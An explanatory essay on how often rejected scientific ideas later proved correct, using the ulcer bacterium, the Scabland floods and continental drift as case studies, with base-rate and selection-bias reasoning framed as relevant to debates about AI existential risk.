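# How often fringe scientific ideas that became mainstream proved correct, and what that implies for AI existential risk

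## What counts as fringe, mainstream and correct

Becoming mainstream does not prove that a fringe idea is correct. In the early 1980s most specialists rejected the idea that a bacterium causes stomach ulcers, but it proved correct, and doctors now treat ulcers with antibiotics. Eugenics, the attempt to improve human populations by controlling who has children, also began at the margins. Many scientists, universities and governments endorsed it in the early twentieth century, but it was wrong, and their successors abandoned it.

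The question matters for AI existential risk, the possibility that advanced AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over the future. For decades few researchers gave that possibility much thought, but governments and leading AI companies now discuss it openly. People on both sides of the argument cite history, some pointing to ridiculed scientists who turned out to be right and others to scares that proved unfounded. Using that history properly requires some care with the words "fringe", "mainstream" and "correct", because their meanings depend on who is speaking and when.

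### Fringe and mainstream

A fringe idea is a claim that most specialists in the relevant field reject or ignore at a given date. A mainstream idea is a claim that the field's specialists, or the institutions that rely on them, treat as established or as a serious possibility. Neither definition depends on whether the claim is true. People often call a theory "fringe" to mean that it is obviously false, and the philosopher of science Laura Gradowski objects to this usage in *Fringe Theories* (2024). She proposes three ways to measure how fringe a theory is without judging it. The first is how far the theory is missing from its discipline's peer-reviewed journals. The second is whether it focuses on anomalies or interprets familiar data through unfamiliar concepts. The third is how many of seven scientific norms it breaks, including consistency with established theory, a known or at least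 possible mechanism, controlled experiments, and a proposer with training in the field.

These measures can disagree. University parapsychologists run careful experiments, analyse them statistically and publish in their own peer-reviewed journals, yet other scientists pay them almost no attention. *Demarcating Fringe Science for Policy* (Collins, Bartlett and Reyes-Galindo, 2017) describes such claims as past their "sell-by date", meaning that the controversy faded from attention, and proponents can often point out, with some justice, that nobody ever thoroughly defeated them. The paper also describes "marshy ground" between the fringe and ordinary science. For long periods physicists did not regard the foundations of quantum theory as a respectable subject, though according to one historian the work proved very valuable to quantum computing and cryptography.

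Philosophers have looked for a firmer line and have not found one that works. Karl Popper proposed that a theory is scientific if some possible observation could refute it. The historian Michael Gordin (2021) describes two problems with this test in *On the Fringe*. A failed prediction may only mean that an instrument was faulty, so it is hard to tell when anyone has refuted a theory. A flat-Earther can also pass the test by naming an observation, however improbable, that would change his mind. Gordin adds that people apply the word "pseudoscience" only to other people's beliefs.

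The lack of a clear dividing line matters less than one might expect for counting how ideas turn out, because the count depends on what specialists thought at a given date. In 1879 the biologist August Weismann, writing in *Nature*, called the suggestion that birds find their way by the Earth's magnetic field "absurd". In 1966 Friedrich Merkel and his student Wolfgang Wiltschko used electric coils to shift magnetic north around European robins, and the robins shifted the direction of their migratory activity to match. Biologists now accept the magnetic sense, so the same claim has moved from fringe to mainstream as specialist opinion changed.

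### Acceptance by whom, and as what

Specialists, scientists in neighbouring fields, governments and the public can each accept an idea without the others. In 2022 the Society for American Archaeology asked Netflix to relabel a popular series about a lost ancient civilisation as science fiction; the public had taken up an idea that specialists thought worthless. Governments sometimes take up such ideas too, with much more harmful results. In South Africa, Thabo Mbeki's administration entertained theories that no virus causes AIDS. On the mainstream account that Gradowski cites, antiretroviral drugs might otherwise have saved hundreds of thousands of lives. A government's endorsement is therefore evidence for a claim mainly to the extent that it listened to people who knew the subject.

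Collins and colleagues advise policy-makers to start from the mainstream consensus. That is sensible when it's clear whose consensus counts, but Luke Muehlhauser, a writer on AI risk, worries in *Is my view contrarian?* about cases where it isn't. For example, it isn't obvious which experts to ask about the existence of God. Most scholars who specialise in the arguments are believers, but nearly all of them believed before they studied the arguments, because unbelievers seldom devote a career to the subject. Philosophers and physicists are mostly atheists, and their beliefs about God had less influence on their choice of field, but they also know less of the specialist literature.

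Muehlhauser found the same difficulty in his own field. He thought his pessimism about advanced AI was plausibly contrarian, because a survey of the most-cited AI researchers had put him somewhat out of step with them. But his impression was that these researchers knew a great deal about current methods and had mostly not thought hard about long-term effects. The people who had thought about long-term effects held no standard credential and had no special record of successful forecasting. The same filter also applied to them, since someone who thinks a technology is far off is unlikely to build a career on it. One reader replied that the comparison with religion was unfair because nobody brings up children to fear AI, and another mentioned the *Terminator* films. When Muehlhauser can find no obvious and trustworthy group of experts, he stops trying to classify the view and stays uncertain.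 Anyone who claims that concern about AI has become mainstream should at least specify the group they mean.

Acceptance is also ambiguous, because specialists may accept that a claim is true or only that it deserves investigation. The economist Robin Hanson relies on this difference in *Contrarian Excuses*, where he argues that outsiders should give most contrarian views a lower probability than standard ones, "though perhaps a high enough probability to warrant further investigation." A geologist who puts the chance of an eruption at one in fifty may still want the volcano monitored. An idea can thus gain journals, conferences and public money because people have come to care more about the stakes, even if hardly anyone has changed their estimate of its truth. AI existential risk is a claim about what might happen, so many who accept it are bound to accept only that it deserves investigation.

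### Correct, and the four outcomes

"Correct" means supported by the evidence now available, which is the only standard anyone can apply. An idea can also be partly correct. Alfred Wegener, for example, was right that continents move but wrong about what moves them. An idea is vindicated if it became mainstream after being rejected and the evidence still supports it. Later evidence could change that judgment, as it could any other. Philosophers raise a more general form of this worry in the pessimistic induction, the argument that current theories are probably false because most successful past theories were abandoned.

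Some ideas, such as eugenics, mix factual claims with values, and evidence can refute only the factual claims. A warning of harm counts as a false alarm only if the danger did not exist or was far smaller than stated. The absence of harm is not enough to show this, because people sometimes heed a warning and sometimes are lucky.

If we ignore partial truth and partial acceptance, an idea can be true or false, and specialists can accept it or not, which gives four possible outcomes.

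| | True | False |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted | A bacterium causes many stomach ulcers; continents move | The factual claims of eugenics, in its heyday; bloodletting as a general remedy, for centuries |
| Not accepted | Birds sense the Earth's magnetic field, before the 1960s; whatever belongs here today | The Earth is flat; the Earth stopped rotating within historic times |

Lists of vindicated rebels, such as those that begin with Galileo, come entirely from the top left cell. They show that such cases exist, but not how common they are compared with cases in the other cells. The bottom right cell is enormous and badly documented, since few historians write about failed ideas that nobody remembers. The astronomer Carl Sagan illustrated the problem by noting that people laughed at Columbus, "but they also laughed at Bozo the Clown." This is selection bias, the error that arises when a case's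 outcome affects its chance of being included in the sample. Nobody can name the current members of the bottom left cell, because recognising one already means beginning to accept it.

The table also separates the share of true ideas that specialists end up accepting (the "True" column) from the share of accepted ideas that are true (the "Accepted" row). The first could be high while the second is low. *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False* (Ioannidis, 2005) gives an example from medical statistics. Suppose a study tests 100,000 gene variants for a link with schizophrenia, about ten of them really have one, and the study can detect 60% of the real links. A variant that just passes the test has only about 12 chances in 10,000 of being a real link, because thousands of irrelevant variants also pass by luck. If the researchers bend their analysis a little towards positive results,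 the figure drops to about 4 in 10,000. Critics have called the paper's assumptions too pessimistic, as *Are most published research findings false in a continuous universe?* (2022) reports, but the gap between the two shares does not depend on Ioannidis's particular numbers. It appears wherever false candidates greatly outnumber true ones.

Many theories proposed by dissident scientists contradict one another, so most of them would have to be wrong even if the physics they attack were wrong as well. Collins and colleagues found that an online database of dissident science listed 2,290 people in 2014. Of these, 249 gave relativity as an interest, 211 gave "new energy" and 81 gave the expanding Earth. At the dissidents' conferences, one speaker would present an electric universe and another an eternal, evolving one, each with a separate replacement for standard physics.

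A base rate is the share of cases in a defined group that had a given outcome, and the group is called the reference class. Most of the difficulty lies in choosing the class. The base rate of being right is close to zero for everyone in that database, but it is presumably a good deal higher for claims that trained researchers published in their field's own journals. AI existential risk could be classed with once-fringe ideas that became mainstream, warnings of catastrophe, or predictions about new technology, and there is no reason to expect these classes to have the same base rate.

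A base rate is a natural starting point for a prior, the probability given to a claim before considering some piece of evidence. The probability afterwards is the posterior. How much it differs from the prior depends on the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Suppose the evidence is that specialists have accepted an idea they once rejected. If specialists often come to accept true ideas and hardly ever false ones, the ratio is large and their change of mind should greatly raise an onlooker's confidence in the idea. If fashion, money or politics can win them over to a false idea just as easily, the ratio is one and the onlooker's confidence should not change. Hanson's advice to contrarians amounts to asking for evidence with a high likelihood ratio. He wants them to point to some outward sign that goes along with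 contrarians being right, and he does not count the fact that contrarians have sometimes been right.

### How tolerant to be

Gradowski thinks that scientists are far too hostile to fringe theories and that this harms science. She generalises from past cases. Fifteen journals rejected Lynn Margulis's paper on endosymbiosis, now the standard account of how complex cells acquired some of their parts from once-independent microbes. Mariners reported glowing "milky seas" 235 times between 1915 and 1993, and others routinely dismissed the reports as hallucinations until researchers found a milky sea in old satellite images in 2005. In medicine, people die because of such delays. She concludes that scientists should let others pursue even theories that look absurd, and should criticise them constructively instead of setting out to debunk them. Tolerating a theory in this sense means letting people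 research it without interference or ridicule. A scientist can do that while completely disbelieving the theory, and it doesn't change how probable the theory is.

The usual objection to tolerating fringe theories is that any one of them is very unlikely to be right, so tolerance would waste effort on a vast number of hopeless cases. Hanson's *Best Case Contrarians* gives a general version: averaged over many topics, accuracy is highest at the median opinion and falls towards the extremes, so a contrarian has to explain why this case is an exception. Gradowski concedes that the vast majority of fringe theories seem to fail, or at least have not succeeded yet. She argues that one can infer little from this, because hostility would produce failures whether or not the theories were any good, and most mainstream theories fail too. She adds that fringe researchers usually fund their own work.

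The point about hostility has some force, because rejection is weaker evidence against a theory if nobody tested it. The bottom left cell of the table may therefore hold more theories than scientists suppose. The point is less convincing where people did run tests. Gradowski herself cites six publications between 1927 and 1966 as failed attempts to show that magnetic fields affect birds' behaviour, which suggests that the lack of a good enough experiment at least partly delayed acceptance of the magnetic sense. The point about mainstream theories seems even weaker, because when one is overturned, a single successor usually replaces it and the many other rivals are still wrong.

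Gradowski states the thesis more cautiously in the 2026 revision of *Fringe Theories*. The abstract now has "several" theories, rather than "many", meeting with ridicule before they succeeded, and the claim is now that intolerance can be harmful to science, rather than that it is. These weaker claims could be true even if only one fringe theory in ten thousand were right, so they give no reason to raise the probability of any particular one.

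## Rejected and then confirmed: the ulcer bacterium and the Scabland floods

Two well-documented cases show what led specialists to accept a true idea they had rejected. In the 1980s two Australian doctors, Robin Warren and Barry Marshall, argued that a bacterium causes most peptic ulcers. Sixty years earlier the American geologist J Harlen Bretz had argued that an enormous flood carved the bare rock canyons of eastern Washington State. In both cases many of the specialists had decent reasons for doubt, and most of them changed their minds once somebody made the right observation, although people often retell both as stories of a lone rebel and a closed-minded establishment.

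### Acid, stress and a bacterium nobody could grow

Peptic ulcers are sores in the lining of the stomach or the duodenum, the first part of the small intestine, and they affect up to one person in ten. For most of the twentieth century, doctors blamed stomach acid. *The 2005 Nobel Prize in Physiology or Medicine*, in the *Medical Journal of Australia*, gives their maxim as "no acid — no ulcer". They studied stress and smoking mainly as factors that might increase the acid or weaken the lining.

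The acid theory had good evidence. People who secreted more acid were more likely to get ulcers, and from the 1970s doctors could prescribe cimetidine (Tagamet) and ranitidine (Zantac), which reduce acid. In Science-Based Medicine's *H. pylori, Plausibility, and Greek Tragedy*, the physician Kimball Atwood puts the healing rate with acid treatment at better than 90%, against about 30% with a placebo. But the ulcers usually came back when patients stopped the treatment, and nobody could say why some people made too much acid.

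Bacteria had once been a serious rival explanation for ulcers. Pathologists had seen curved bacteria in stomachs since the nineteenth century, and in the usual history, summarised in Šešelja and Straßer's *Heuristic Reevaluation of the Bacterial Hypothesis of Peptic Ulcer Disease*, researchers pursued both hypotheses until 1954. That year an American study of 1,180 stomach samples found no such bacteria, and enthusiasm then declined, according to the review *Helicobacter pylori Infection*. In *Rethinking the history of peptic ulcer disease and its relevance for network epistemology*, Radomski, Šešelja and Naumann (2021) call the abandonment premature. By 1980, most specialists thought they had good grounds to disregard the bacterial theory.

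Warren was a pathologist at the Royal Perth Hospital. In 1979 he noticed spiral bacteria in a biopsy from a man with gastritis, an inflammation of the stomach lining, and over the next three years he found them in many more specimens. Marshall, a trainee in internal medicine, joined him in 1981. Most physicians thought the stomach was too acidic for bacteria to survive there for long, as the philosopher Paul Thagard (1997) explains in *Ulcers and Bacteria I*. Researchers later found that the spiral bacteria survive by burrowing under the mucus and making ammonia, which neutralises the acid around them.

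To identify the bacterium, Marshall and Warren had to grow it. Laboratory staff threw out some thirty cultures because nothing had appeared within 48 hours. In April 1982, staff left one culture in the incubator for five days because of a four-day Easter weekend and a busy laboratory, and colonies appeared. The bacterium was a new species, which biologists now call *Helicobacter pylori*.

Between April and June of that year, Marshall also collected biopsies from 100 patients due for an endoscopy, an examination of the stomach through a flexible tube. Separate departments coded the questionnaires, endoscopy reports and microbiology, and nobody saw a patient's complete results until the statistician had everything (Thagard, *Ulcers and Bacteria II*, 1997). Only patients with gastritis had the bacterium, and all 13 patients with duodenal ulcers had it. *The Lancet* published the study in 1984.

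The result was unlikely to be a coincidence. *H. pylori* infects more than half the world's population (Santos-Dutra, da Costa and colleagues, *Helicobacter pylori*, 2026), but even if half of all patients carried it regardless of their illness, the chance that 13 out of 13 would carry it is only about 1 in 8,000. The study could not show whether the infection or the stomach damage came first. The bacterium might settle more readily in a stomach that something else had already damaged, and Marshall and Warren wrote that a study of this kind could not prove cause and effect.

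### What Marshall's drink showed

The traditional way to show that a microbe causes a disease is to satisfy Koch's postulates: find the microbe consistently in diseased tissue, grow it in pure culture, and then produce the disease with that culture. Marshall tried the last step on pigs and failed. So in July 1984, after an endoscopy had found his stomach healthy, he drank beef broth containing the bacteria, about a billion of them according to *Acute gastritis and the Nobel prize* in The Biomedical Scientist. After a week he was vomiting and had putrid breath, and on the tenth day an examination found that the bacteria had established themselves. A biopsy showed gastritis. He began taking an antibiotic on the fourteenth day, and his symptoms disappeared within 24 hours.

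This showed that the bacterium can infect and inflame a healthy stomach, so it does not need prior damage to cause gastritis. A second volunteer, Morris, also swallowed the bacterium and got gastritis, as Kate, Maroju and Ananthakrishnan (2013) report in *Helicobacter pylori Infection and Upper Gastrointestinal Disorders*. Neither experiment showed that the bacterium causes ulcers. Marshall never developed an ulcer, despite the headline of a magazine article by Weintraub (2010), *The Doctor Who Drank Infectious Broth, Gave Himself an Ulcer*.

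As late as 1995, nobody had produced an ulcer by giving someone the bacterium. A sceptical doctor, John Graham, argued in *The Lancet* that *H. pylori* might therefore be an opportunist that accompanies ulcers without causing them. Thagard thinks requiring such an experiment is too strict. Researchers can't reproduce typhoid fever or leprosy in animals in a form that resembles the human illness, yet doctors have long accepted that bacteria cause both. Removing the microbe and seeing whether the disease goes away also tests causation just as directly.

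### The eradication trials

Marshall and his colleagues ran that experiment at the Royal Perth Hospital between 1985 and 1987, on 100 consecutive patients who had both a duodenal ulcer and the infection. They randomly gave each patient either cimetidine or bismuth, a metal compound that inhibits the bacterium, and either the antibiotic tinidazole or a placebo. Tinidazole failed without bismuth because the bacteria quickly became resistant, but with bismuth it cleared the infection in 20 of 27 patients. At ten weeks the ulcers had healed in 92% of the patients who were free of the bacterium and in 61% of those who still had it. Within a year they had come back in 21% and 84% respectively.

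These large differences left room for doubt because they compare patients whose infection cleared with patients whose infection persisted, and patients were not randomly assigned to those groups. A patient who takes every pill on time might be more likely both to lose the bacterium and to heal for some other reason. Critics also suspected that the bismuth explained the results, since it may protect the stomach lining directly. Bismuth also darkens stools, so patients could guess what they were taking. In Houston, David Graham (not the sceptic John Graham) and his colleagues found that 95% of the patients whose ulcers had healed on ranitidine alone relapsed within two years, and all of them were still infected when treatment ended. The treatment that did better in that study also contained bismuth.

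*Effect of ranitidine and amoxicillin plus metronidazole on the eradication of Helicobacter pylori* (Hentschel et al., 1993) reports an Austrian trial of 104 infected patients whose duodenal ulcers kept returning. Everyone took ranitidine for six or ten weeks. For 12 days, half of them also took the antibiotics amoxicillin and metronidazole, and the other half took identical-looking placebos.

| Result | Ranitidine and antibiotics | Ranitidine and placebo |
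|---|---|---|
| Bacterium eradicated | 46 of 52 patients | 1 of 52 |
| Ulcer healed at six weeks | 48 of 52 | 39 of 52 |
| Ulcer returned within 12 months | 4 of 50 | 42 of 49 |

Ulcers came back in 8% of the patients on antibiotics and 86% of those on placebo. Both groups took the same acid drug, so differences in acid treatment can't explain the gap, and neither can bismuth. The researchers assigned the treatments, so differences in how conscientious the patients were can't explain it either. The middle row helps explain why the acid theory had looked so good. Ranitidine healed most ulcers without antibiotics, and a doctor who looked only at the first six weeks would have seen a fairly modest difference between the groups.

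Of the patients who took the antibiotics, 15% had side effects, mainly diarrhoea. Atwood argues that before 1984 a responsible doctor could not simply have tried antibiotics on ulcers. There are many antibiotics and many bacteria, and without a cultured organism nobody knew which drug to use. A safer treatment that worked, at least temporarily, was already available.

### How quickly specialists came round

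In February 1994 the US National Institutes of Health held a conference to settle how doctors should treat ulcers. The organisers chose the 14 panel members because they had not taken sides. The panel heard 22 researchers, including some who still doubted the theory, and concluded that ulcer patients with the infection should receive antibiotics. It thought the strongest evidence was that ulcers recurred less often after the infection was eradicated. Many physicians were still prescribing acid-reducing drugs alone in 1996, and some patients had to tell their doctors about the new treatment. Marshall and Warren received the Nobel Prize in 2005.

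The accepted theory was more modest than "bacteria cause ulcers". Most people with *H. pylori* never get an ulcer, and many people get ulcers without it, chiefly because they take aspirin, ibuprofen or similar painkillers. By Thagard's figures, these drugs caused about a third of gastric ulcers in the 1990s. Hektoen International, a medical history journal, still attributes most peptic ulcers in developed countries to the bacterium, but it adds that ulcers had begun to decline by 1950, long before anyone treated the infection. Where fewer people carry the bacterium, painkillers and other causes must account for a larger share of ulcers. Acid also matters. In a 1995 Dutch trial, bismuth and two antibiotics cured 83% of patients, while the same treatment with an acid-suppressing drug cured 98%.

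*Publish or perish*, an essay on scientific publishing, sums up the reception of Marshall and Warren as "Nobody believed them". This is partly true. In 1983 the Australian Gastroenterology Society accepted 59 of the 67 papers submitted for its meeting but rejected Marshall's. Referees for *The Lancet* disliked the 1984 paper. Walter Peterson, one of the sceptics, told Good Morning America that Marshall called him and his colleagues the "Acid Mafia" and came across as a zealot.

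But *The Lancet* did publish the paper, a year after printing letters from both men about the bacterium. Marshall presented the work at a workshop in Brussels in 1983, and microbiologists, who had no stake in the acid theory, began finding the bacterium in their own patients. By 1989 researchers had published well over 100 papers on it. One cancer researcher thought Marshall's claims were "totally crazy" and set out to disprove them, but became convinced that the infection is a major factor in ulcers and stomach cancer. Thagard found no resistance even from the makers of Tagamet and Zantac, who stood to lose a fortune.

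Thagard also reports that there was little evidence for the ulcer claim in the mid-1980s. Gastroenterologists who found the idea interesting were annoyed to hear speakers promote it at conferences without experimental support. Their complaint seems fair, because results from eradication trials began to appear only in 1987. Ten years passed between the *Lancet* paper and the NIH conference, and researchers needed much of that time to recruit patients, treat them and wait a year or two to see whose ulcers came back. Some of the delay was avoidable, because funding agencies in the United States and Canada were slow to see the importance of the work, and researchers paid for many early experiments with money diverted from other projects.

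John Lykoudis has a much better claim to have been ostracized. He was a general practitioner in a small Greek town who decided in 1958 that ulcers were infectious and began treating them with a pill containing three antibiotics. Atwood, drawing on a sympathetic biography, says Lykoudis eventually claimed to have treated 30,000 patients with almost perfect results. The *Journal of the American Medical Association* rejected his paper in 1966. In 1967 he asked the Greek health minister for a trial in a state hospital, supervised by eminent professors, with 50 patients on his pill and 50 on conventional treatment. The authorities refused, and the next year a disciplinary committee fined him. He died in 1980.

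Lykoudis was probably right, but it is hard to see how an outsider could have known it. He never saw or grew the bacterium, and his evidence consisted of testimonials. Atwood compares him with Nicholas Gonzalez, a promoter of alternative treatment who also relied on selected cases, complained about regulators and pleaded for proper trials. Other theories of the period that blamed infection for disease did badly. As a medical student in the 1970s, Atwood would have bet that sarcoidosis, Crohn's disease and rheumatoid arthritis would all prove to be infections, but more than thirty years later nobody had found an infectious cause for them. Some early twentieth-century psychiatrists were so sure that bacteria caused insanity that they had patients' teeth, and sometimes their colons, removed. None of this excuses the refusal to run a 100-patient trial, which would have been cheap.

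### Bretz's flood

In the Channeled Scabland of eastern Washington, patches of deep, fertile soil alternate with tracts of bare black basalt cut by dry canyons. Bretz, who taught at the University of Chicago, took students there every summer from 1922. They mapped waterfalls with no river, mounds of gravel high above the valley floors, and channels that ran over the ridges from one valley into the next. Because an ordinary river stays in its valley, Bretz inferred that a huge volume of water had filled the valleys and spilled over the ridges in hundreds of places.

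In *The Spokane Flood debates* (2008), the geologist Victor Baker notes that Bretz avoided any mention of catastrophe in his first paper on the region. In the second, also from 1923, Bretz wrote that "it was a debacle which swept the Columbia Plateau." He had just received tenure and become an editor of the *Journal of Geology*, which published the second paper. Baker adds in *J Harlen Bretz* (2023) that, as an editor, Bretz could have approved the paper himself.

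Bretz also said his theory would be wrong if the Snake and Columbia river valleys showed no signs of a great flood, because all the water had to leave through them. When he examined the valleys, he estimated that the water at Wallula Gap, where all the channels converge, had stood more than 200 metres above the modern river, and he found a flood delta covering 500 square kilometres around Portland. A colleague calculated a flow of about 160 cubic kilometres a day.

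Most geologists disliked the idea from the start. Since the nineteenth century they had preferred to explain landscapes by slow, familiar processes, partly in reaction to writers who used giant floods to support the Bible. On 12 January 1927 the Geological Society of Washington devoted a meeting to Bretz's theory, and National Geographic (2017) describes what followed as a "beatdown". Several members had prepared criticisms. Oscar Meinzer thought that the Columbia River, swollen by melting ice, could have carved the landscape over a long period. The four outlets of one basin lay at about the same height, which suggested that water had poured through all of them at once, but Meinzer proposed that the river had cut them one at a time and that later earth movements had brought them level. According to glaciers.us, only one of the critics whose comments appeared in print had visited the area.

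The critics were right, though, to reject Bretz's explanations for the source of the water. He had suggested that it came from the ice sheet to the north, melted by either a sudden warming or a volcano beneath it. James Gilluly calculated that neither could have supplied enough water, and nobody has since successfully defended either suggestion.

In 1910 Joseph Pardee of the US Geological Survey had already described the actual source of the floods, Glacial Lake Missoula, an ice-age lake in Montana that held some 2,000 cubic kilometres of water behind an ice dam. He suggested the lake to Bretz in a 1925 letter, but Bretz thought it too small and too recent, and Pardee made only a minor comment at the 1927 meeting. By 1928 Bretz had changed his mind, and in 1929 he told the Geological Society of America that the ice dam had burst. Popular accounts such as University of Chicago Magazine's *Legacy*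 credit Pardee with supplying the missing source in 1940, but that date is about a decade late. Bretz had named the right lake by then, though most of his colleagues were still unconvinced because he had little evidence that it had emptied suddenly.

The most serious of several rival explanations in the 1930s came from Richard Foster Flint of Yale, who later wrote the standard textbooks on glacial geology. After four summers of fieldwork, he argued in 1938 that "leisurely streams with normal discharge" had formed the scablands, and that the gravel mounds were the worn remains of river terraces. He could point to similar terrain along the Snake River in Idaho, where nobody had proposed a flood. In 1968 another geologist showed that a different ice-age flood had scoured that area too.

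### Giant ripples

In June 1940 Pardee gave a talk at a scientific meeting in Seattle about ridges on the floor of Camas Prairie, a basin in Montana that had once been under Lake Missoula. The ridges were shaped like the ripples a current leaves in sand, but they were made of coarse gravel and were up to 15 metres high and 150 metres apart. They were evidence that deep water had rushed out of the lake. Pardee did not say where the water had gone, but members of the audience did. Flint, who had missed the talk, then led a field trip to the scablands. At each stop he had picked to illustrate his own theory, other geologists explained the features by a flood from Lake Missoula.

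Bretz returned to the Scablands in 1952, aged about 70, with two colleagues, one of whom had the job of doubting every interpretation. Since his work in the 1920s, a government irrigation project had produced detailed maps and excavations. These showed that the gravel mounds were bars laid down under water, as Bretz had thought, and that many had giant ripples on top. One set of ripples ran across a surface that Flint had described as a river terrace. Bretz and his colleagues published their findings in 1956, and the encyclopedia entry *Bretz, J Harlen* describes the ripples as especially important in convincing the sceptics.

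By the 1960s the field evidence was overwhelming, though Flint's 1971 textbook covered the subject in a single sentence that did not mention a catastrophe. In 1979 the Geological Society of America gave Bretz, then 97, its highest award, the Penrose Medal. By then geologists had also revised his theory. They now think there were many floods from Lake Missoula, and by the 1980s they were arguing about how many.

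### Ten years and forty years

Specialists took about ten years to accept the ulcer theory after the *Lancet* paper, and about forty to accept the flood. Much of the difference comes from the subjects. Gastroenterologists everywhere had ulcer patients and endoscopes, so any sceptic among them could repeat the experiment and have an answer within a couple of years. Nobody could repeat an ice-age flood, and the evidence lay in a remote region that most of Bretz's critics had never seen. Marshall also had a second audience in microbiologists, whereas Bretz had to persuade the geologists who had already rejected his theory.

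Both disputes lasted as long as each side could explain the same facts. Bacteria in ulcer patients might be a cause or an opportunist, and a mound of gravel might be a flood bar or an old terrace. The falling recurrence rate in Hentschel's trial and the giant ripples were different because the fringe theories predicted them and the standard theories had no good explanation for them, which gave them very high likelihood ratios. Filling a gap in the theory did much less to settle the dispute. Bretz's critics had complained that he had no source for the water, much as critics of continental drift complained that nothing could move a continent. Yet few of Bretz's critics changed their minds when he named the correct lake in 1929.

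An onlooker could reasonably have thought the flood claim in 1927, or the ulcer claim in 1984, was probably false and still wanted somebody to check it. Doctors mostly did check, at least once Marshall and Warren had a bacterium to show them. From the 1920s on, Bretz asked geologists to come and look at the rocks.

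## Right in outline, wrong in mechanism: continental drift and childbed fever

Bretz believed in his flood for several years before he found the right source for the water. Two other well-known rebels never found the right cause. Alfred Wegener, a German meteorologist, argued from 1912 that continents move, but he was still wrong about what moves them when he died in 1930. Ignaz Semmelweis, a Hungarian doctor in Vienna, sharply reduced deaths from childbed fever in 1847 by making doctors wash their hands in a chlorine solution. He thought decaying flesh on their hands caused the fever, but the cause was bacteria. Whether Wegener and Semmelweis count as correct depends on which of their claims one scores.

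### Wegener's evidence

In 1910 Wegener noticed on a world map that the coast of Brazil would fit the coast of Africa. Wegener (1922), in *Die Entstehung der Kontinente und Ozeane*, recalls that he ignored the idea at first because it seemed improbable. A year later he came across a survey of fossil evidence for a former land connection between the two continents, and by January 1912 he was lecturing on it.

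Geologists already knew much of the evidence. *Glossopteris*, an extinct plant, left identical fossils in South America, Africa, India and Australia, which geologists usually explained by supposing that land between them had since sunk. Wegener objected that continents consist of lighter rock than the ocean floor and float on the denser material beneath, a principle called isostasy, so they could not sink to the sea bed. If the land connections had existed, the continents must therefore have moved apart.

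The rocks matched too. O'Hara (2018) explains in *Continental Drift* that the mountains of the South African Cape continue south of Buenos Aires, and that the ancient gneisses of Brazil resemble those of West Africa. Wegener compared the continents to pieces of a torn newspaper whose edges fit and whose lines of print run across the tear. Two edges might fit by chance, but chance becomes a less likely explanation with each line that also matches.

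Wegener's evidence from past climates was at least as good. About 300 million years ago, glaciers left deposits in South America, southern Africa, India and Australia, while tropical coal formed elsewhere. If the continents had been where they are now, ice would have covered much of the southern hemisphere and reached across the equator into India. When he put the continents back together, the glaciated areas formed one region around the South Pole.

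### Forces that could not move a continent

Wegener proposed two forces to explain the drift. One was the "pole-flight force", a slight pull towards the equator that the Earth's rotation exerts on any floating block whose centre of gravity lies above that of the material it displaces. The other was the tidal pull of the sun and moon, which he thought might drag continents westward. He put the pole-flight force at no more than about one two-millionth of a continent's weight, but hoped it could still move continents over millions of years. He suggested that the rock of the ocean floor might behave like sealing wax, which shatters under a hammer but flows under a small, steady load. He admitted that nobody knew whether the force was strong enough to start the rock flowing.

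The Cambridge geophysicist Harold Jeffreys calculated that the forces Wegener proposed were too weak to move continents. Arthur Holmes, a British geologist who believed in drift, accepted the result. In *Radioactivity and Earth movements*, he puts the pole-flight force at no more than about 5,000 dynes per square centimetre, roughly the pressure under five centimetres of water. The tidal force would have to be ten billion times stronger to move continents, and at that strength it would stop the Earth's rotation in about a year.

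Jeffreys also argued that the ocean floor was too strong for continents to plough through, because if it were that weak, undersea mountains would have flattened out long ago. Wegener added to the problem by claiming that resistance from the Pacific floor had crumpled the front edge of the Americas into the Andes. He therefore needed the same rock to be weak enough for continents to move through and strong enough to crumple them.

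Wegener thought he could show the movement directly. Expeditions had measured the longitude of north-east Greenland in 1823, 1870 and 1907, and the results seemed to put it 420 metres further from Europe by the second date and another 1,190 metres further by the third, an average of 19 metres a year. He believed Greenland had broken away from Europe only 50,000 to 100,000 years ago, which implied 11 to 21 metres a year at that spot, so the measurements appeared to fit his theory.

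Both were badly wrong. The explorers had calculated their longitudes from observations of the moon, and the stated errors of 124 to 256 metres reflected only how closely the readings in each set agreed with one another. One critic, F. Burmeister, warned in 1921 that the true error could be as large as the whole supposed movement. Danish surveyors then measured a site in west Greenland in 1927 and again in 1936, from the same pillar and with a much better instrument. At 19 metres a year, the site should have moved about 170 metres. *The Supposed Westward Drift of Greenland* (1939) quotes the survey's director as saying that the two measurements gave practically the same result, and that Wegener had "overrated" the accuracy of the explorers' observations.

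### Why geologists said no, and why Americans said it louder

Much of the criticism was sound. Wegener had matched ridges of glacial debris in Europe and North America as if the two continents had still been touching in the last ice age, which one American geologist called "ludicrous". Discussion at a British meeting in 1923 was inconclusive, but everyone there agreed that he had dated the opening of the North Atlantic much too recently. Others asked why mountain-building came in episodes if the continents drifted all the time.

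But the critics' alternative was weak. In 1933 Charles Schuchert and Bailey Willis proposed that isthmuses like Panama had once linked the continents and then subsided. Many American geologists accepted this even though, as the historian of science Naomi Oreskes points out in *Continental Drift*, the only evidence for the isthmuses was the fossils they were meant to explain.

Opinion differed a good deal between countries. Wegener had eminent supporters in Switzerland, South Africa and Britain, but at a symposium on his theory held by American petroleum geologists in New York in 1926, seven of the American contributors opposed the theory and, by O'Hara's count, one supported it. *American Intransigence* (2007) disputes the common view that the symposium's papers were good enough to justify rejecting every form of drift.

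Oreskes traces American hostility to drift to three commitments. American geologists thought a good scientist should weigh several hypotheses against the evidence, but Wegener stated his conclusion in the first chapter of his book. They also had a successful version of isostasy, in which the crust floats at different heights because its density varies. Drift implied that compression had thickened the crust in some places, which this version did not allow. And they interpreted past climates by assuming that the present is a reliable guide to the past, whereas Wegener treated today's map as just one arrangement among many.

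O'Hara prefers a simpler explanation, that most of the best evidence lay in the southern hemisphere, where few American geologists had worked. The historian Homer Le Grand likewise emphasised that geologists tended to judge a global theory by the region they knew. NCSE's *The Rocky Road to Acceptance, Part 2* says drift seemed to Americans to answer "questions that nobody was asking". These explanations are compatible, and the regional one also explains why the South African Alexander du Toit was so enthusiastic. He spent five months in South America in 1923 comparing its rocks with those at home, and concluded that the similarities favoured drift.

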